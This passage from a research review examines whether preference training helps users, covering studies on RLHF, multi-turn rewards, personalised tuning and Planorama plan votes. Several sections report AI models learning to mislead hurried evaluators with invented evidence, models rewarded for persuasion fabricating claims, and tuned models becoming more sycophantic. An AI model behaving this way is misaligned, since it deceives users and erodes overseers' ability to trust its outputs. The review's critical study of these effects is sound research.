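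Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbots had tried to persuade them, and by a non-significant 1.2 points in the search group. Only about a third had initially kept the book, so a 5-point fall means that roughly one in seven of those people changed their mind. This reaction was far smaller than in the RLHS study, but these readers had learned only that the chatbot had a motive, and none had yet opened the book. A false claim about a television's resolution is also more serious than an enthusiastic description of a novel. And these models promoted books because they were instructed to, so the experiment doesn't test what preference training does by itself.

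*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) includes evidence on what happened after real purchases, from randomised experiments that a large international shopping platform ran in 2023 and 2024. One experiment gave some customers a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase, while the control group had no live help at that stage. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3%, mostly because more people bought something. If it had won those extra sales with false promises, we would expect more returns and worse reviews. Fang and colleagues found neither across the experiments that had such data.

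This is the best available sign that shopping chatbots needn't work like the one in the RLHF arm, but it is limited. Many disappointed customers won't bother to return a cheap product across a border, and Fang and colleagues can't separate the effect of the chatbot's information from that of its persuasion. The platform also had a reason to keep returns low. One of the researchers worked for the platform, and two others were paid or unpaid consultants to it.

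*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension that, unlike these experiments, asks people to rate the same advice before and after acting on it in their own lives. When the extension detects a chatbot conversation about a topic such as shopping, travel or job applications, it asks the user to rate the conversation on six qualities, including accuracy and trustworthiness. When it later detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation in the user's email, it asks whether they would now rate the conversation differently.

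Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, 71 of which received a second rating. Trust changed significantly (*p* = 0.045), and most of the changes were downward. Participants attributed them to things like checking other sources or looking at the options again. The direction fits the RLHS argument, but the evidence is weak. With six independent ratings and no real change in any of them, at least one would fall below *p* = 0.05 about a quarter of the time, and 71 ratings from eight people provide less information than 71 independent ones. Gebreegziabher and colleagues present the results as exploratory. They also point out that a related event doesn't prove the person acted on the chatbot's advice, so some of the second ratings may have come from people who had ignored it.

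## Standard RLHF, multi-turn training and personal fine-tuning tested on people

RLHS changes when people give feedback. Researchers have also tested three other kinds of training with people: standard preference training, training that rewards a reply for how the rest of the conversation goes, and fine-tuning on each user's own past choices. Researchers defined success quite differently across these experiments, so some show more than others about whether the training helped users.

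### Evaluators who accept more wrong answers

People who ask a model about a long document they have no time to read must decide whether to believe the answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes that decision harder. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025, but the models were small and are now old (Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming).

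In the reading task, the model received a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), along with the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and had to choose one and argue for it. In the programming task, its solution to a problem counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average. This let Wen and colleagues measure separately whether an output was correct, whether a person approved it, and how much reward it earned in training.

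They trained with three rewards. For reading, they used one reward model trained on people's judgements of earlier answers and arguments, and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. Because the rule substitutes for human approval, the programming run is RLHF only in a loose sense.

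Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage but had only three minutes, and reading it properly would take about fifteen. Ten students of computer science or electronics judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run it on their own test cases. No participant knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and participants earned more for a correct verdict than for a wrong one.

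| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely changed. With two possible answers, guessing would be right 50% of the time. Evaluators of the reading answers did only a little better than that before RLHF, and in one of the two settings they did worse than that afterwards.

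The error rate is more informative here than the share of wrong outputs accepted. Evaluators could answer "unsure", which counted as a rejection, so a model that only argued more decisively would have won more approval for both right and wrong answers. If about half the answers are correct, the extra approvals of right answers roughly offset the extra approvals of wrong ones, and the error rate stays about the same. The error rate rose in all three settings, so evaluators got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

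Wen and colleagues give *p*-values for the rise in error rate (0.003, 0.003 and 0.049) but no confidence intervals. If the average evaluator's error rate rose by about as much as the overall one, the 95% intervals are roughly 6 to 26 points and 3 to 12 points for the reading settings, and 0 to 29 points for programming. The rises in wrongly accepted outputs each have a margin of error of at least 13 points either way, because they are based on the roughly 100 questions per setting that both versions of the model got wrong.

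Evaluators' comments suggest that arguments for wrong answers became more consistent after RLHF and that their invented evidence became more relevant. Before RLHF, these arguments often contradicted themselves or cited something irrelevant. Faulty programs also became more tangled, with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading the code. One such program passed all four of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds versus 540), so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

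When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for true correctness, the models did get more answers right, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the original reward caused the problem. In December 2025, Chandna and colleagues published a review of the experiment's code that showed the reward was poor. In the reading task, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The code also cut the language model's passages to a fraction of their length, and in 86% to 88% of examples the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer.

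Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, giving both models the full passage and using the newer Llama 3.1 with step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned to do little better than guess, so most of the gain came from restoring the missing text. They report that Wen and colleagues regard the limited information as part of the design, since real evaluators cannot check long articles either. This is a fair description of evaluators with three minutes, but a less convincing reason to train a model on questions it cannot answer.

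This criticism does not invalidate the human measurements, because people did accept more wrong outputs from these models. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or the other two training runs. In programming, the code had cut about a third of the problem descriptions, which is a milder fault. So the experiment supports the claim that if a reward cannot distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones, optimising for it can make errors more convincing to people in a hurry. It gives no usable estimate of how often competent RLHF does this, especially for current models.

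Later work is consistent with the conditional claim. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models rewarded only for shifting a receiver's belief. On one set of test cases with stubborn receivers, fabricated claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six after 100 training steps. Showing people the case for and against an answer may be a partial remedy that requires no retraining. In a human study, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), a high share of the answers that people judged correct after reading one-sided explanations were wrong. That share was lowest among people who read both sides. The reading task used one-sided arguments throughout, which probably made the evaluators' job harder than necessary.

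### Rewarding a reply for the turns that follow

Standard RLHF scores one reply at a time, which is a disadvantage for a model that asks questions. Suppose a user wants a function that splits a text file into words and has not said what to do with capital letters or very common words. A model that guesses produces a complete-looking program, while a model that asks has produced nothing yet. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward each reply according to how the conversation is likely to continue. For a reply *m* at turn *j*, given the user's goal *g*, the reward is

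$$\text{MR}(m_j) = E_{\text{future turns}}\big[R(\text{whole conversation} \mid g)\big]$$

and the score for the whole conversation is

$$R = S(\text{final result}, \text{reference}) - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + R_{\text{judge}}$$

*S* compares the result with a reference solution, for example by checking whether the final code passes its tests. The middle term penalizes length. The last term is a model judge's score from 0 to 1 for qualities such as engagement.

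To estimate the expectation, GPT-4o-mini plays a user who knows the goal and continues the conversation for up to two more turns. The system does this three times for each candidate reply and averages the scores. When training uses DPO, the reply with the higher average becomes the preferred one of the pair. The length penalty, *λ*, is 0.0001 per token for documents and 0.0005 for code and maths, so a conversation of 2,000 tokens loses 0.2 for documents and the maximum of 1 for code and maths. In the word-splitting example, a judge of immediate helpfulness scored the guess higher, but the forward-looking reward was clearly higher for the questions because the simulated user's answers led to a correct program.

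This is a better training signal than a vote on a single reply, since it depends partly on reaching the goal. Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and compared it with the original model, both with and without instructions to ask questions. With simulated users, they report an average relative improvement of 18.5% in task performance over the better of these two baselines. Accuracy on 200 maths problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, or eight more problems solved. The judge's interactivity score for document writing rose much more, from 0.62 to 0.92, but the training also rewarded that kind of engagement.

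For the human study, 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. They chose a topic from a list, made notes, and had at least eight exchanges with the assistant. They rated the interaction every three turns, and at the end they rated both the interaction and the finished document, all on a scale from 1 to 10.

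Wu and colleagues report that their training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the untrained model. Users of the trained model rated their documents 8.50 on average, and 56.9% of them gave a rating of "very good" (9 or 10), compared with 39.3% of the untrained model's users. These shares differ by exactly 17.6 percentage points, so the reported rise in satisfaction appears to be this difference and is probably not a 17.6% rise in an average score. The shares of users who rated their document at least "good" were almost equal, at 91.4% and 88.5%.

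The paper's text contains no confidence intervals, but the percentages fit groups of 58 and 61 people. At those sizes, the 17.6-point difference has a 95% interval from about 0 to 35 points. For the share of people who found the assistant highly engaging (63.8% against 42.6%), the interval is about 4 to 39 points. The saving in time is harder to judge. Conversations lasted 28.4 minutes on average, so 10.4% is around three minutes. If times had a standard deviation of ten minutes, the 95% margin of error would be about 3.6 minutes either way. People also had to complete eight exchanges whether or not they were finished, so a shorter conversation may not mean they finished the task sooner.

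A bigger limitation is that only the writers scored quality, just after spending half an hour on the text, and nobody else judged it against a standard. Still, the comments suggest that the assistants behaved differently. One user of the trained model praised it for "making you think of things you never thought of", while a user of the untrained model complained that it agreed with nearly everything. A user of the instructed model said it asked the same questions "over and over", and Wu and colleagues found that users of the trained model spent 15.6% less time than users of the instructed one. So training seems to have taught the model something that prompting did not about when to ask questions.

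How well the method works may depend on the simulated user. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) reused the writing tasks in a study of 283 people. They trained one small assistant with a language model told to role-play a user, as in CollabLLM, and another with a model fine-tuned on what real users had typed to chatbots. Participants saw two assistants' replies side by side at each turn and picked one. The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons against the assistant before training (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%), and the one trained with the more realistic simulated user won 58.1% (54.3% to 61.8%).

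In conversations with its own role-player, however, the first of these assistants had raised its judges' score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, so a large gain in simulation disappeared with real people. This does not directly refute CollabLLM, because Suh and colleagues used a smaller model and had model judges score whole conversations, without simulating how the conversation might continue after each reply. They also measured preferences turn by turn, and a preference for a reply is weak evidence about the finished text. Still, the lost gain is a good reason to distrust the simulated half of the CollabLLM results.

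An experiment on image generation gives better evidence that multi-turn training can help people reach a goal. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) took detailed descriptions of photographs and hid some of the details from an assistant. The assistant questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own description. Its reward was the share of hidden details that it recovered, so recovering six out of eight earned 0.75. The underlying idea, called the value of information, is that a question is worth asking to the extent that its answer is expected to improve the result. For a furniture advertisement showing a family at breakfast, for example, asking what the table is made of is more useful than asking what the family is eating.

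In simulation, with the same number of questions, the trained assistant recovered 78% of the hidden details and the untrained one 28%. When neither could ask anything, they recovered 14% and 15%, so the training had improved the questions and not the guesses. In a preregistered study, 76 people tried to recreate photographs, each doing three rounds with each assistant. They answered up to 15 questions per round and could stop at any time. With the trained assistant, the final images matched the photographs significantly better, after significantly fewer questions and in less time. An embedding model, which represents images as lists of numbers, measured the match. This is an imperfect measure of likeness, but it doesn't depend on how pleased the participant was. The study also assigned participants their goal, whereas people who want a picture rarely have the finished picture in front of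 them.

### A model tuned to each person

People disagree about what makes a good answer, so a model trained on everyone's preferences might suit nobody. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRISM-X* using PRISM, a 2023 dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot replies and described how they wanted AI to behave. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to talk to models trained on those ratings.

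Each person compared four models without knowing which was which. The base model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preferences. A second model had further DPO training on the pooled PRISM ratings. A third learned from the same ratings with a personal component: ten learned vectors, specific to the user, that the system places in front of the prompt. Its training loss mixes two versions of the DPO loss,

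$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{DPO}}(u) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{DPO}}(u_0)$$

where *u* is the actual user, *u*₀ a generic one, and *α* sets the balance between them. The "personal" model therefore also learned from everyone else. The fourth model was personalised by prompt, with either the user's demographic details or a summary of their profile and past ratings in its instructions. Some participants got an 8-billion-parameter version of it and others a 70-billion one.

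Participants held conversations on four themes: anything they liked, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. For each theme, they picked the best of four opening replies, talked to all four models for at least two minutes, and then ranked and rated them.

| Model | Picked after the first reply | Rating compared with base, 0–100 scale (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned with a personal component | 31.8% | +5.8 (4.5 to 7.1) |
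| Tuned on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 (3.0 to 5.7) |
| Base | 22.0% | – |
| Personalised by prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 (−4.9 to −2.3) |

The rankings after the conversations followed the same order. The personal model's odds of coming first were 1.7 times those of the base model, compared with 1.6 times for the pooled model and 0.8 times for the prompted one. The personal model's lead over the pooled model was not significant in the rankings (*p* = 0.31) and was 1.5 points in the ratings. About three quarters of the rating gain therefore came from training on participants' own preferences pooled with other people's. When asked hypothetically, participants would pay 43 cents a week more for the personal model than for the base model.

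The poor result for prompting applies to small open models with simple prompts. The prompted models also did poorly because their replies were short. Their opening replies averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 355 for the two tuned models, and every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being picked by 1.57. Once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the prompted models' disadvantage in the rankings was no longer significant, but the personal model kept a significant lead over the base model.

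Tuning also changed the content of the replies. An automatic grader scored them from 1 to 10 on several traits, and the tuned models scored 0.46 higher on being specific, 0.50 higher on sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) and 0.63 higher on behaving like a friend. Among replies of equal length, one more point for specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for behaving like a friend. If we multiply each score difference by the associated rating increase, specificity accounts for roughly 2.2 points of the gap of about 7 between the tuned models and the rest, and the other two traits together account for roughly 1.8. These are associations and the split is rough, but it suggests that people preferred the tuned models partly for their more useful content and, to a similar extent, for agreeing with and befriending them.

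Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with simulated users. GPT-4o received each participant's profile and either ranked the four real transcripts or held its own four conversations and ranked those. Averaged over all participants, the models' overall scores from the two versions correlated with the human scores at 0.99 and 0.98. These correlations are less impressive than they sound, because each is based on only four models, and the version that used the real transcripts ranked the pooled model above the personal one.

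The simulation predicted individuals' preferences poorly. It identified a person's favourite model 40.1% of the time from the real transcripts and 32.3% of the time from its own conversations, while guessing would give 25%. Perfect agreement can't be expected, since people's own ratings and rankings in the same session gave the same favourite only 68.8% of the time, but the simulated users were far closer to guessing than to that figure. The order in which the models were listed also strongly affected their rankings. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the model listed first as best in 44.9% of cases and the one listed last in 7.2%. Among people, the share for every position was between 23% and 29%.

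Errors of this kind cancel out over 1,855 randomised comparisons, so the averages can be right even though the individual predictions are mostly wrong. The simulated users also rewarded long and sycophantic replies about as much as people did. A developer who only wants to know which model people will prefer on average may therefore get a correct answer from simulated users, but that answer will reflect the same bias towards length and sycophancy. The simulated users were of little use for personalisation, which depends on individual predictions.

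The simulated users also conversed differently from real ones. They wrote polished prose, flattered the assistant, and avoided subjects such as abortion that people raised freely. When a real user became more sycophantic, the model tended to do the same on the next turn, but with simulated users it became slightly less sycophantic. A test with simulated users would therefore have missed the escalation. The simulator, GPT-4o with a profile in its prompt, is fairly crude by current standards. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that simulators trained on real conversation logs give ratings that correlate better with people's than prompted simulators do.

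### Approval, satisfaction and preference as evidence of help

Of the three main experiments, only the one on reading and programming compared people's decisions with an answer key. If an evaluator's goal is to know which answer is right, the error rate measures how often they fail to reach it. Approval rose by 6 to 14 points while evaluators reached that goal less often, so a team that recorded only approval would have reported an improvement. The study cannot show whether the models helped, because it had no comparison group that spent the three minutes with the passage but without a model's argument.

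How well the ratings in the writing study measure success depends on what the document is for. If someone writes a story for their own pleasure, their satisfaction with it is close to being the goal. A personal statement has to persuade an admissions tutor, but the study didn't collect tutors' opinions. Having readers score such documents without knowing which assistant each writer used would turn the same experiment into a test of goal completion.

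PRISM-X is the largest of the three studies and measures preference most carefully, but it provides the least evidence about whether the models benefited people. Its participants had subjects to talk about but no task to complete or fail. Kirk and colleagues recorded which models people liked, found engaging, spoke to first and wrote to at length. A person who got good advice from the conversation about emotional wellbeing could have produced the same scores as one who was merely flattered. To tell them apart, the researchers would have had to ask participants how they were some weeks later.

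## Plans that users prefer and plans that help them

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can tell in advance which help will work by collecting votes and results on the same tasks. They built Planorama, an interface in which people answer questions by following step-by-step plans that language models wrote. The plan that won the vote was more helpful only slightly more than half the time, and the researchers conclude that alignment's core assumption "completely fails" for these plans. The votes do look like a poor guide to which plan helps more, but the measure of helpfulness was too noisy to show how poor a guide they are.

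### One round of Planorama

A round starts with a question, such as where the first tsar was born, and two plans for answering it. The participant votes for the plan they expect to help them answer more accurately and quickly, or calls it a tie. The software then assigns one of the two plans at random, regardless of the vote. It shows that plan one step at a time ("find the first tsar"), and the participant can type an intermediate answer before going on to the next step. Participants have a calculator for maths questions and a Wikipedia search for trivia. Anyone who gives a wrong final answer can try again until 180 seconds have passed, but only a correct first try counts as a success.

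126 people worked on 300 questions with 600 plans. They made 5,584 comparisons and followed a plan 4,388 times. Half the questions were maths word problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and half were trivia questions that require several facts. Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Qwen-2 72B and Llama-3 405B) wrote the plans and were told not to give away the answer or any intermediate result. Participants came from university courses and online forums. They earned course credit or a dollar per question, and the twelve best performers received another $50. Instead of voting, a third of the participants could switch plans midway. Few did, and Balepur and colleagues dropped the attempts in which someone switched.

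The conditions of this test favor stated preferences. Participants had to say which plan would work, a narrower question than which one they liked. Unlike typical RLHF evaluators, they were also about to do the task themselves, with a bonus at stake.

### Separating the plan from the person

Nobody could follow both plans for the same question, because they would know the answer after the first. Each plan therefore went to different people, and only a handful of them, so one plan could easily get the stronger solvers by chance. To correct for this, Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's skill and each question's difficulty together.

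In its simplest form, the Rasch model, person *j* has a skill *θⱼ*, item *i* has a difficulty *βᵢ*, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry curve again, with a person and an item in place of two answers.

In Planorama, an item is a question together with one of its plans. Suppose 80% of people succeed with plan A and 80% with plan B, but A's users have a skill of 2 and B's a skill of 1. An 80% success rate means that skill exceeds difficulty by 1.39, so A's difficulty is 0.61 and B's is −0.39. Plan B is more helpful because its users succeeded just as often with less skill. The question is the same for both plans, so only the plans can explain the difference in difficulty. Each person's skill is estimated from everything else they did in the study. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021)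 point out in *Item Response Theory*, a review of the field, that modelling people and items separately lets researchers compare people who answered different items, which a plain total score does poorly.

Balepur and colleagues used the two-parameter version, which adds a discriminability *γᵢ* for how sharply success depends on skill:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(\gamma_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)\big)$$

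They modelled the time *t* that people took in a similar way, using only correct answers, since a slow failure could mean either confusion or persistence:

$$\log t_{ij} \sim \text{Normal}\big(\mu + \gamma_i^{\text{time}}(\beta_i^{\text{time}} - \theta_j),\ \sigma^2\big)$$

If *μ* is 3.5, someone whose skill matches the difficulty typically takes *e*^3.5, or about 33, seconds. If the difficulty is 1 higher than their skill and *γ* is 0.5, they typically take about 55 seconds. Each item has a single number, which is rescaled to give its difficulty for accuracy and its difficulty for time. Of two plans for a question, the one with the lower number counts as more helpful.

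The plan that the single ranking counts as easier may not be better for everyone, because plans also differ in discriminability. Suppose one plan has difficulty 0 and discriminability 0.5, and another has difficulty −0.2 and discriminability 2. The second counts as more helpful, and a person with a skill of 0.5 succeeds more often with it (80% against 56%). But a person with a skill of −1 succeeds only 17% of the time with the second plan, against 38% with the first. The model also uses one skill for both a person's accuracy and their speed, so it poorly describes someone who is slow and careful. The usual response-time model, set out in *A Multidimensional Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Ability* (2018), gives each person a speed separate from their skill.

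### How often each signal picked the more helpful plan

Balepur and colleagues compared this measure of helpfulness with several signals that a developer might use instead. One was the majority vote. Another was the choice of a model judge, GPT-4o, which saw each pair of plans in both orders; if it didn't choose the same plan both times, the pair counted as a tie. They also built a GPT-4o agent that carried out the plans with a calculator and a search tool, and recorded which plan it did better with. Finally, six reward models scored the plans. Ties in the votes or the judge's choices counted as half right, so guessing would score 50%.

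| Signal | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' votes | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o agent carrying out the plans | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

Each subject has 150 questions, so the figures for each have a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. Pooling the two subjects gives 53.8% for the votes (interval 48% to 59%), 57.5% for the judge (52% to 63%) and 60.0% for the agent (54% to 66%). The votes are therefore consistent with guessing, while the judge and the agent did somewhat better.

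The judge beat the voters by 11 questions out of 300. Balepur and colleagues suggest that this is because outsiders may be less biased about what helps, but a lead that small could easily be chance. The agent's 62.7% is also uncertain, since an appendix gives 58.0% for what appears to be the same comparison.

Balepur and colleagues report that reward models predict what people prefer better than what helps them. This is true of all six models in trivia, but of only two in maths when compared with users' votes. More surprisingly, the models gave the higher score to the plan that worked better for the agent only 35% to 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. The models agreed with one another on 73% to 91% of pairs, so they are far from six independent tests.

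### A verdict from seven attempts

All these percentages treat the more helpful plan as known. It was an estimate from very few attempts, since 4,388 executions of 600 plans make about seven per plan. (The paper's summary of its data gives averages of 8.99 for maths and 7.86 for trivia, which would need more than 5,000 executions.)

Suppose people succeed 90% of the time with one plan and 80% with the other, and seven people try each. The better plan has more successes 55% of the time, the two tie 27% of the time, and the worse plan has more successes 17% of the time. If we count each tie as half a correct choice, choosing the plan with more successes identifies the better plan about 69% of the time.

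A voter who always recognised the better plan would then agree with the observed winner only 69% of the time. In general, if the label is right with probability *q* and the voter with probability *a*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = qa + (1-q)(1-a)$$

With *q* = 0.69, the expected agreement is 0.31 + 0.38*a*. Solving for *a* with the votes' 53.8% agreement gives a true accuracy of about 60%, and the 95% interval widens to between 45% and 75%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general version of this formula, with separate error rates for right and wrong answers, to correct scores from model judges. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies it to human labels.

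The answer depends heavily on how much the plans really differ, as three possible gaps show:

| True success rates | Label is right | Implied accuracy of votes | Implied accuracy of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 85% | 60% | 68% | 98% |
| 90% and 80% | 69% | 60% | 76% |
| 90% and 60% | 91% | 55% | 62% |

If the typical gap is 30 points, label noise is a minor problem and the votes are close to useless, but if it is 5 points, the agent is nearly perfect and the voters are right two-thirds of the time. Participants' overall accuracy was a little over 80%, which leaves limited room for large gaps, but the distribution of gaps is unknown.

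These calculations are rough. Planorama's label also draws on time, which adds some information but is noisy. If individual times have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, a plan that really takes 10% less time will have a lower average over seven people in only about 65% of comparisons. The formula also assumes that the label's errors are unrelated to the voters' errors. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) explains that the same score against imperfect labels can correspond to different true accuracies, depending on how the errors overlap. Voters are probably better at spotting big differences between plans, where the label is also more reliable. If so, the formula overestimates their accuracy.

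As one defense of the label, Balepur and colleagues report that five runs of their estimation procedure agreed perfectly on which plan in each pair was more helpful (a kappa of 1.0). All five runs used the same 4,388 executions, so their agreement shows that the computation converged, but not that seven other people would have produced the same answer. Splitting the executions randomly into two halves and comparing the labels from each would test that, and the data are public.

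They also found that the better plan in each pair had clearly higher accuracy than the worse one. But they used the same results to decide which plan was better and to measure the gap, which produces a gap even between equally good plans. Two plans that both have a true success rate of 85% will differ by 14 points on average after seven attempts each.

Item response theory also can't make up for missing data. *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* (Weber, Becker and colleagues, 2026) gives 500 people as the usual recommendation for the two-parameter model, and samples below 100 produced inadequate estimates in its simulations. Those simulations were for linking different tests, which is more demanding than ranking two plans, and Planorama's model uses prior assumptions that keep its estimates from becoming extreme, but seven is still far below 100.

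The label contains some real information. The agent's results don't depend on which people tried which plan, so if the label were pure noise, the two would agree more than half the time only by chance. The agent's 60% agreement with the label is therefore useful evidence about the label as well as the agent.

Votes matched the more helpful plan more often under one of the other definitions of helpfulness, which weakens the last defence, that these definitions gave similar results. When Balepur and colleagues used accuracy alone in maths, the votes matched the more helpful plan 49.7% of the time. When they used time alone, the figure was 61.3%, with an interval of about 54% to 69%. This was one of several comparisons, so the higher figure may be luck, but it fits the idea that people can see which plan is quicker but not which one will lead them into an error.

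### Getting the plan one voted for

Another of the study's findings depends much less on the label. The software assigned plans at random, so participants sometimes got the plan they had voted for and sometimes the other one. Comparing their results in the two cases shows what people gain from getting their choice, without anyone having to decide which plan is better. The comparison also allows for differences in taste. If people disagreed but each knew what suited them, majority votes would predict little, but individuals would still do better with the plans they chose.

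In both subjects, people were about as accurate and about as fast with the plan they had voted for as with the one they had voted against. Balepur and colleagues conclude that individual differences don't explain the mismatch between votes and helpfulness, and that training models on each user's own preferences would not remove it.

This comparison is good evidence against very accurate votes on plans that differ a lot, but it is too imprecise to distinguish slightly useful votes from useless ones. If two plans differ by 10 points in success rate and people pick the better one with probability *a*, people who get their choice should do better than people who don't by 10 × (2*a* − 1) points. That advantage is 10 points if votes are always right and 2 points if they are right 60% of the time. If two thirds of the executions followed a vote, divided evenly between maths and trivia, and few votes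 were ties, each subject had about 730 executions of the chosen plan and 730 of the other. At a success rate of 85%, the margin of error on the difference is then about 3.7 points, which is larger than the 2-point advantage.

Voters read both plans before they followed one, so a person who got the plan they disliked could remember the other and use it instead. They could also ignore both, since an adult with a calculator can solve many school maths problems without a plan. Either would make the two plans look more alike than they are.

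Choosing by vote would have improved users' results by a few points at most, either because people misjudged the plans or because the plans were nearly equal. Which explanation is right hardly matters to a developer who has to choose between such plans, but it matters a great deal for the larger claim about alignment. If people misjudged the plans, preference data are probably misleading for other tasks too. If the plans were nearly equal, there was little difference for the votes to predict, and the experiment provides little evidence about advice where the difference between good and bad is large, as in the shops where one chatbot lied about televisions.

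### What the votes responded to

Balepur and colleagues tested whether five surface features of the plans could predict users' votes: the number of steps, the words per step, the overlap in wording with the question, the variety of the vocabulary and a standard readability score. The features explained 12% of the variation in users' votes in maths and 14% in trivia. They explained more of the variation in the combined choices of the judge and the reward models, at 37% in maths and 58% in trivia. They explained essentially none of the variation in helpfulness to users in maths and 5% in trivia.

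Users voted for plans with fewer and shorter steps. In trivia they also favoured plans that repeated words from the question, and in maths they favoured plans with repetitive vocabulary, perhaps because "find *x*, find *y*" looks orderly. The models also favoured plans that repeated words from the question but, unlike the users, they favoured plans with more steps in trivia.

Balepur and colleagues call these preferences shallow biases, but in trivia users were right to prefer brevity. Plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step were significantly more helpful there, so the models' preference for more steps was mistaken. Noise also partly explains why votes were predictable and helpfulness was not. Each helpfulness label came from seven attempts, and no feature can predict the random part of that label. The vote shares came from somewhat more data, about 10 or 19 votes per pair depending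 on how one reads the paper's totals.

Balepur and colleagues then read all 129 questions on which the majority had voted for the less helpful plan. Some of the plans had flaws that appeared only when people used them. One question was which country the sport played by the Auckland Aces comes from. Most people voted for a plan to look this up in a single search, but when one user tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page called "Super Smash". The other plan split the search in two, and everyone who used it got the answer right.

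The wording of plans also misled people. For a question about the notable works of the film director Andrew Stanton, users preferred a plan to find his "biggest box office hit" over one to find his "major films". Five people typed the first phrase into the search tool and got the page for *John Carter*, which was a flop. For a maths question, every voter chose a neatly structured plan that led to a wrong answer over a correct plan that ended with an unnecessary instruction to round the result.

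In the most striking case, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, with 4 free throws and 5 two-pointers per game, and users must find how many three-pointers she averages. The popular plan uses totals, so 345 − 60 − 150 leaves 135 points, or 45 three-pointers, which is 3 per game. The other plan divides by the number of games first, so 23 − 4 − 10 leaves 9 points, or 3 three-pointers. Both plans are valid, but only 30% of people got the right answer on their first try with the popular plan, compared with 100% with the other. Balepur and colleagues think people chose the more familiar method. The second plan also uses much smaller numbers, which is easy to overlook before doing the calculations.

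These explanations are plausible, and records of what people typed support some of them, but they may not all explain real mistakes. If the label is right 69% of the time and the votes 60%, then about 50 of the 129 majorities had picked the better plan. Anyone looking for reasons why those voters went wrong would probably still find some, because every plan has something odd about it.

### Correct plans that people carry out badly

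Developers could stop asking people which plans they prefer and instead train models to write correct plans, using automatic checks like those already used for maths and code. To see whether this would be enough, Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by users and the agent to follow the least helpful plans. They sorted the failures by cause: a wrong step, an ambiguous step, a valid step carried out wrongly, a step the user skipped, or a copying error. Most failures were valid steps carried out wrongly. For example, one step was to multiply the number of letters in "Jessica" by the price per bracelet, and the user counted six letters instead of seven.

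Balepur and colleagues infer that plans also need to be simple, clear and engaging enough for people to follow. This seems right as general advice, since a valid plan doesn't help someone who can't carry it out. But the 100 failures are weak evidence for it, because picking the plans with the worst results also picks those whose users happened to make mistakes. A person can miscount the letters in a name under any plan, and without a matching set of failures from the most helpful plans, we can't tell whether such mistakes are more common with the unhelpful ones.

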